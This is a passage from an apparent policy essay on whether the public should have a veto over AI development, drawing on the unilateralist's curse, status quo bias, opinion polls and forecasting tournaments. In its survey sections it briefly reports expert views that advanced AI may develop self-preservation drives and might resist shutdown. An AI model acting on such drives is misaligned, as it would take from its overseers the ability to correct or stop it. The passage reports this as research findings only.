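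Most of the gain from the public's veto comes from saying no more often. Tossing a coin to decide whether to veto each plan that elites had approved would reduce the loss from 11 to 8. Refusing every plan would reduce it to 5, because half the plans are good and refusing each of those loses 10. The public does contribute some judgement, since it lets through 40% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones, and so joint consent does slightly better than refusing everything. Elites could raise their own standards instead, but a company that collects the profits from a new system and bears only part of the harm has little reason to.

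Correlated errors make a second body less useful. If the two equally accurate bodies always made the same mistakes, both rules would give the same loss as one body, 11. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, joint consent approves 12% of bad plans and rejects 28% of good ones, and the loss is 7.4 instead of the 3.8 for independent errors. Letting either body act gives a loss of 14.6 instead of 18.2, so correlation reduces the harm from that rule. The cautious public's errors would overlap as much as possible with those of elites if elites approved every bad plan the public approved, and the public rejected every good plan elites rejected. Joint consent would then give a loss of 8, the same as the public deciding alone, which is better than 11 but worse than refusing everything.

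Adding more bodies helps only up to a point. When independent bodies with error rates of 20% must all agree, adding a third lowers the loss from 3.8 to 2.8, but adding a fourth raises it to 3.0, because the group then rejects 59% of good plans. Even the third is worth having only if its reviews cost less than about 1 per plan. Sah and Stiglitz work out the best size for each type of organisation, allowing for the cost of each evaluation, and the best level of consensus for a committee. Sah (1991) cites an engineering theorem by Moore and Shannon that enough unreliable components, suitably arranged, can form a completely reliable system. But this requires an infinite number of components, and therefore an infinite cost.

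### The unilateralist's curse

AI development today is closer to a polyarchy than to a hierarchy, since a company does not generally need its rivals' consent to train a more powerful model. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that such arrangements produce too much action even when everyone means well. They consider several agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would significantly affect the others. If each agent acts on her own judgement of whether the step is worth taking, it happens more often than it should.

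This happens because each additional body that can act alone is another chance for error. One body with the error rates above approves a bad plan 20% of the time. If five bodies with the same error rates can each go ahead independently, at least one approves the plan 67% of the time, and with ten this rises to 89%. The body that acts tends to be the one that most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

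This supports a public veto better than it supports a public power to start. If the public could launch AI projects that elites had refused, it would be one more agent that might act on an overoptimistic estimate. A veto makes it more likely that good plans are blocked. If ten bodies each independently reject 20% of good plans and any of them can block, only 11% of good plans survive. Whether a power is a veto or a power to start depends on the decision. A right to halt AI development is a veto over new systems, but it is also a power to start a pause. If many bodies held that right, the one that most overrated the danger would tend to use it.

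Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. One objection is that many useful changes began with people who acted without general agreement. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that the principle's proponents concede that history does not clearly support it. This is a serious problem for a general rule of conformity, but less so for a rule about dangerous AI. History contains many failed experiments that harmed a few people and left others free to learn from them. It could not contain a unilateral act that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

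The curse also limits what one country's public can achieve. Suppose two countries can each build a system whose effects would reach everyone, and in each a single body decides, with error rates of 20%. Either may act, so the expected loss is 18.2. Giving the cautious public in one country a veto lowers this to 11.5. Without a second country, the same veto would lower the loss from 11 to 4.4. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. The veto still reduces the total loss in the example, but mostly because the example assumes that wrong approvals do far more harm than wrong refusals and that a bad system does the same harm whoever builds it. Trump's concern is partly about who builds a system first, which the example ignores.

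### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The cautious public in these examples rejects 60% of good plans, and critics suspect that the real public would also reject many good plans out of attachment to the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. By this definition, preferring the present is not a bias if there are good reasons for it.

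One study asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service, and only 5.7% chose the service the other group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable option. It is hard to explain such a large gap by differences in what the two groups needed. In another experiment, people were much more likely to choose an investment when it was described as already part of their portfolio, even though they were told that switching cost almost nothing.

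Part of the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Most changes bring both, so people who overweight the losses will reject some changes that are worthwhile on balance. Bostrom and Ord also mention omission bias, a preference for a harm caused by doing nothing over a smaller harm caused by acting.

Bostrom and Ord's test for the bias applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse. The next question is whether she thinks lowering it would also make things worse. If she does, she is claiming that the present value is better than any value close to it. Few values have that property, so she owes an explanation of why the present one does. If she has none, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Their example is human intelligence. People who object to a safe way of raising it would generally object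 to lowering it too, and Bostrom and Ord find no good reason to think that its current level is the best one.

The same test applies to opinions about the pace of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 US adults, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Earlier that year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

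If the quantity is the pace of development, most of these people pass the test easily, because they think a faster pace would be worse and a slower one better, and so do not claim that the present pace is best. The minority who call the pace about right could be accused of status quo bias on this measure unless they can explain why the present pace is best. In a YouGov poll (2026), they were 22% of Americans, and they were more common among adults under 45 than among older ones. They may well have an explanation, for instance that the present pace balances new medicines against time for safety work.

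A critic would say that pace is the wrong quantity to test, because the public is attached to the present level of AI, or to the present way of living and working, and wants to slow AI down to stay near it. The test is then whether people would also object if AI became less capable than it is now. Someone who wants AI to be neither better nor worse than it is today would have to explain why its current level happens to be ideal.

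The available polls suggest that this describes only some of the public. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but more pessimistic than optimistic overall. People who want slower development evidently think AI should improve beyond its present level. Support for a pause is harder to interpret. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. That would hold AI at its present level, perhaps for a long time, but people could support it out of concern for safety rather than because they like AI as it is now.

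Attachment to present jobs is a stronger candidate for status quo bias. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said that protecting US workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. Some of this support may be loss aversion, since the jobs that AI would destroy already exist and the ones it might create do not. Some of it reflects a real loss, because a worker whose career ends at 50 may never recover what she had. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs may justify keeping things as they are, but warn that people easily overstate them, since the costs come once and the benefits can be permanent. For AI, this argument concerns the pace of change as much as its direction. If the change takes thirty years, many of those workers will retire first, but if it takes three, most will have to find other work.

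A third candidate for the status quo is current policy, under which companies largely decide how fast to build. Slowing them down would be a new intervention, so a preference for leaving things alone would favour continued rapid development. Officials who decline to intervene could be showing status quo bias in this sense, while the public asks for a change.

A judgement can pass the reversal test and still be unsound. Bostrom and Ord suggest that people may find it easier to vividly imagine a new technology's harms than its benefits, which could lead them to prefer a slower pace even if they have no attachment to the present. But Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models are also calling for a slowdown, so that regulation can catch up. This makes simple fear of novelty a less likely explanation for the public's view, but it is weak evidence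 that the public is right, because people may have picked up the view from those leaders. *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara's 2025 report for Fox News, describes a poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage risks and two in ten chose rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. The question gave voters at least one argument for speed, though it did not mention lives that faster progress might save.

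### Irreversible harm and the price of delay

Bostrom and Ord also discuss risk as a reason to avoid change. If the possible gains from a change are small and the possible losses very large, it may be prudent not to make it. They add that uncertainty alone favours neither change nor the status quo, because the results could also turn out much better than expected. For them, the decision depends on whether the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

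Approving any change with a positive expected value is too simple a test if waiting can reveal more about the danger. Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 5% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Releasing it now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45, so it passes the test. A year's delay would reduce the gain to 90 but show for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer could then release it only if it was safe, which makes waiting worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so a person who prefers to wait in this case is not biased against change.

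The case for waiting disappears if either assumption fails. If nobody learns anything during the year, delay is worth only 35.5, and the developer should release the system now. If someone could switch off a dangerous system after a loss of only 20, immediate release would be worth 94. With the irreversible loss of 1,000, delay is the better choice if it has a more than 19% chance of exposing a dangerous system before release. The polls show that most Americans want a slower pace, but the value of a slowdown depends on how the extra time is used, so its supporters need to say what developers and regulators would do with it.

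Delay can also cause deaths. Bostrom and Ord, defending human enhancement, note that diseases need cures and that greater intelligence could help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, literature or music. The argument applies fairly directly to AI, except that enhanced people would presumably still share human interests, while an advanced AI system might not.

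About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to 0.375 points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the chance of extinction by a full percentage point should want to wait in either case, but someone who puts the entire chance of extinction at 0.01% should not. The case for waiting is stronger if we also count the people in future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct.

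Omission bias could lead the public to neglect the harm done by slowing AI down. If a slowdown delays the invention of a drug, the families of patients who die without it won't know that the slowdown was responsible. Victims of an AI accident would be easier to identify. If people weigh only the harms they can see, they will reject too many good plans, as the cautious public does in the worked example.

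A temporary veto would reduce the loss from wrong refusals. The example sets that loss at 10 because the benefits of a good plan are lost for good. Suppose instead that every refusal lapsed after a year and that a year's wait meant a loss of only 2. The cautious public's veto would then be worth having even if the loss from a wrong approval were just 10, since the expected loss would be 0.78 with the veto and 1.2 with elites alone. But if the public kept renewing its refusal, the losses from delay would add up until the veto was again worse than none.

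## Surveys of what the public and AI specialists believe and know

The error rates in those examples were hypothetical. Surveys cannot measure the real rates, because most of AI's effects have not appeared yet. They can show whether the public is more wary of AI than specialists are and whether the two groups fear the same things.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), published by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The adults answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. No complete list of AI experts exists, so the researchers invited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and the expert results describe only those who replied.

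| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than to harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
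| Very or extremely concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The public and AI specialists disagree most about AI's overall effect and its effect on jobs. They largely agree about misinformation, bias and the people in charge. Majorities of both groups worry more that regulation will be too weak than that it will go too far.

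The public sometimes expects less harm than experts do. Among experts, 62% thought AI would leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts were also much more likely to think that AI would already drive people around better than professional drivers (51% against 19%). The public seems to have been less worried about driving jobs because it had a lower opinion of AI's abilities.

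Part of the gap between experts and the public arises because fewer women than men are AI experts. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women giving the same answers, the overall figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%, narrowing the 39-point gap by roughly 6 points.

### How much risk and benefit count

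People can view AI more favorably because they expect less harm, expect more benefit, or mind the harm less. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tried to separate these reasons. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, using 71 short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs". Each participant rated 15 of the scenarios on how likely they were within ten years, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall.

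The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Experts rated their overall value at −4, compared with −20 for the public.

To estimate how much risk and benefit count for each group, Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and then used linear regression. This method finds the equation that best predicts people's overall value scores from their risk and benefit scores. The results were

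public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If two members of the public differ by 10 points on risk and agree on benefit, the equation predicts that their overall values will differ by 3.6 points, compared with about 2 points for two experts. Benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

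The difference in weights that Brauner and colleagues emphasise does not explain why the public's overall verdict is worse than the experts'. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −20, the same as the public's own value. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly better than the experts' own −4. The experts' equation gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower point, and these differences roughly cancel. The gap comes from the two groups' different ratings of how risky and how useful the scenarios are, which is closer to a difference in risk estimates than in risk tolerance.

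This interpretation assumes that people judge risk and benefit first and form an overall view afterwards. But someone who already dislikes AI might call every scenario both dangerous and useless. Such dislike could explain more of the public's answers than of the experts', since the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public and only −0.30 among experts.

### Agreement about harms and disagreement about benefits

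*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between the public and specialists, at least about harms. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team surveyed 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had written AI papers, about three quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations. Some of the questions came from 2023 surveys of the British public. From a list of AI's possible negative effects, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

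The public was much less optimistic than the researchers about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, and only 3% fell under existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common.

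The 3% figure depends on which answers the coders counted. Separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and human disempowerment contained up to another 9% of answers. One of these answers warned that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, was approaching before we were ready for it. Including all four categories would raise the figure to at most 12%, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories.

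A person's top worry is also different from her risk estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name job losses as her top worry, because she is almost sure they will happen. The British public were not asked the open question that researchers answered, so nobody knows what share of the public would have named extinction.

### Why the studies give different pictures

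These results conflict less than they seem to. Judging whether AI will be good overall means weighing harms against benefits, and specialists expect far more benefits than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A scientist with this view could share most of the public's worries and still expect AI to have a positive effect on the country.

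In the German study, the public and the experts broadly agreed about which of the 71 scenarios were more likely, but the experts' ratings were higher on average. The correlation between the two groups' average likelihood ratings was 0.73. One exception to the experts' higher ratings was the destruction of humanity by AI, which the public rated as more likely than the experts did.

Results depend heavily on which specialists are surveyed. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public. All were volunteers, mostly European, who answered in 2025 after seeing the survey on mailing lists, social media or a survey-exchange site. The public was again more negative. 83% thought AI's present effect on society was bad, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the longer term, the figures were 77% and 51%. The practitioners were far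 more negative than Pew's experts, 15% of whom expected a negative effect on the country, and more negative even than Pew's public, at 35%. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

Specialists' views also vary with where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. In the 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much. Surveys of mostly academics may therefore understate how far the public's views differ from those of the people who build the most powerful systems. None of these studies reports separate results for company leaders, who have the most influence over what happens.

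Differences in how many people say "don't know" can distort a comparison. Loakman and Lin found the public more opposed than practitioners to training AI on copyrighted work without consent (90% against 64%). O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of academic researchers wanted companies to be required to get explicit permission from creators, but only 37% of the British public did. However, a quarter of that public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group wanted explicit permission.

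As with Caplan's economists, a gap between experts and the public does not by itself show which group is mistaken, and sometimes neither is. For example, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expect AI to benefit them personally, but respondents are answering about their own lives, and people who work on AI may well gain more from it. Whether someone considers AI's effect on the country positive depends partly on how much they value better medicine compared with secure jobs.

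The likelihood ratings in the German study are easier to check, since many of the scenarios will either have happened or not by the mid-2030s. Until then, the correlation of 0.73 could reflect shared insight or shared mistakes.

### How worried the public is now

Most of these comparisons date from 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. About half (53%) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

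Like answers about the pace of AI, these figures do not show how likely people think a catastrophe is. To learn that, researchers have to ask for a number. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, since she and everyone she loves would die if it happened.

The 73% of Americans who were concerned about human survival were answering a direct question about it, while the 3% of researchers who named existential risk were each naming a single worry. Comparing the two figures to conclude that the public exaggerates the danger would be especially misleading. Experts also express concern when asked directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated,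 so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Worry also varies between countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes a 2026 survey of 32 countries in which Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons were among the more nervous and less excited. Americans were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. US polls therefore describe one of the more pessimistic publics. AI may affect some economies worse than others, so people in different countries could disagree about its economic effects without anyone being wrong. But human extinction would affect every country, so if national publics gave very different estimates of its probability, at least some would have to be wrong.

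Ipsos also found that American workers, despite their gloom about the job market, were less likely than people worldwide to expect AI to replace them personally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among 2,519 US adults surveyed in October 2025. On a five-point scale of risk, 49% chose one of the two highest levels for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. In a representative sample, people's own risks should roughly average out to the risk for the average American. Many respondents therefore probably underrated the danger to themselves or overrated the danger to others, though the survey cannot show which.

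### What each group knows

The public's worries would deserve less weight if they came from basic misunderstandings about AI. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Although 42% had never used a chatbot, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But people can get this right without knowing how a chatbot produces the text.

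Eom and colleagues asked about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots present as fact. The table shows how many people agreed with true statements or disagreed with false ones.

| Statement | Right | Neither | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
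| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up, so more people understood that AI can be wrong than had heard this said. On every statement, people were more likely to be undecided than wrong. All the wrong answers involved trusting AI too much, so people who gave them would tend to underestimate a risk. But the test could not detect the opposite mistake, such as believing that chatbots are wrong most of the time.

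The public may also fail to notice much of the AI it encounters. In Pew's survey, 79% of experts thought people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. People can easily overlook the AI in a map app or a bank's fraud checks, although the experts may have been generalising from their own habits.

Specialists also have gaps in their knowledge, including about the ideas most relevant to catastrophe. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two thirds of participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

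| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

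These figures somewhat overstate the experts' ignorance. Coherent extrapolated volition is an obscure term, and 41% of the same experts were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a type of statistical model from their own field. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Still, a third of them had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, which is a large share for a group whose views on AI risk carry so much authority.

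Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

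Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they disagree with it. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about safety or take a job in it. Participants also read one of four short texts, three of which warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and Field found no clear change in their views afterwards. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that knowing the arguments would make experts more worried.

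### Whether ignorance makes a risk estimate wrong

Someone can estimate a risk well without understanding its cause. Most airline passengers cannot explain what keeps an aircraft in the air, but they can learn from accident records that flying is safe. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so people without technical knowledge have to rely on specialists, who disagree, or on general reasoning about powerful technologies and the companies that sell them. They may reach a reasonable estimate but will find it hard to check.

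Knowing how AI works helps with some estimates more than others. A person who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a reliable reference book will underestimate the chance that it gives her bad medical advice. She can correct that mistake by learning that it generates text from patterns in its training data. Knowing this helps her much less to judge whether a future system would resist a shutdown, or whether a government would act in time.

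In the survey by Eom and colleagues, education made almost no difference to perceived risk. Among people with a high-school education or less, 48% chose one of the two highest levels of risk for society, compared with 49% of those with some college education and 48% of those with a four-year degree. If ignorance were the main cause of the public's fears, one would expect better-educated people to be less afraid. Better-educated people did see more benefit, with 21%, 26% and 28% of the three groups, respectively, choosing one of the two highest levels. AI researchers and the British public likewise agreed more about harms than about benefits.

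General education is only a rough guide to what people know about AI, and studies that use closer measures have had mixed results. Brauner and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. They also cite a study by Novozhilova and colleagues in which people with more technological competence trusted AI more.

Experience with AI does not seem to remove worry about it. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), a Pew survey found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Yet only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one.

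Loakman and Lin argue that the public needs to be better informed about AI and that practitioners should engage more with people outside the industry. Better information would probably correct mistakes about hallucinations. It may also reduce correlated errors, since people who cannot assess the arguments themselves often depend on the same few sources. Specialists can have this problem too. An engineer who has never read safety research may get her view of extinction risk from the same headlines as everyone else.

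## Forecasts by the public, specialists and superforecasters

Researchers can check whether a forecast with a number and a date was right, which they can't do with a worry. They have collected such forecasts about AI from the public, specialists and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters have no special power over AI, but their forecasts are a useful benchmark here.

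The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but it would be 0.30 if she claimed to be certain the system would pass.

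The score is much less useful for very unlikely events. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, someone who gave it a 1% chance will score 0.0001 and someone who gave it 0.1% will score 0.000001, although the first person thought it ten times as likely as the second did.

The public's pooled forecast has done fairly well on ordinary questions about the near future, but predicting AI itself has been much harder for everyone. ForecastBench tests how accurately AI models predict things like inflation, riots and sporting records. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the median forecast from a sample of the educated public once ranked second on it, behind superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. A year later, in autumn 2025, it ranked 22nd because many AI models had overtaken it.

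### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to a post that Williams wrote with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A separate sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions in a survey.

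By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects that included AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Some of this gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to think and could read each other's arguments. The scores also measure general accuracy rather than how well graduates judge AI.

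As individuals, the participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasts of little change were usually accurate.

With AI it did not pay. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the progress that occurred on four tests.

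| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time.

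Experts forecast AI more accurately, but these four results are not independent tests, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models affected all of them. On green technology, experts did worse than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so their better forecasts about AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

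The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it was more accurate than simply predicting no change.

The institute also tested whether people who scored better on short-term questions held particular views about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This could be partly because the participants were similar in skill, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, the graduates' poor scores don't show that they overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

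### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now surveys all three groups with the same questions about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the survey began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for differences in outlook between keen survey-takers and people who would never join a panel.

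The public usually expects slower AI progress than experts do. In the first three waves of the survey, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Carelessness does not seem to explain this difference. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress.

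The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an exception, in forecasts of when three companies with at most five full-time employees each would be worth $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with events, including one about a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks mostly involve software. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when this horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters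 Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

AI has very probably reached an 80% horizon of eight hours, meaning that it can complete tasks that take a person eight hours with an 80% success rate. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure probably refers to a 50% success rate, which METR often uses for its headline figures, so it does not by itself show that the 80% horizon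 has reached eight hours. But if the 80% horizon has grown at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours in early October and had reached about ten and a half hours by the 20 November update.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a higher estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, but this is a reconstruction from another index of AI capabilities rather than a METR measurement. Both estimates depend on how long the tasks take people, which is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing the lower estimate of ten and a half hours by 2.3 gives less than five hours, but at the reported rate of growth the horizon would still reach eight hours by about February 2027, earlier than any group's median.

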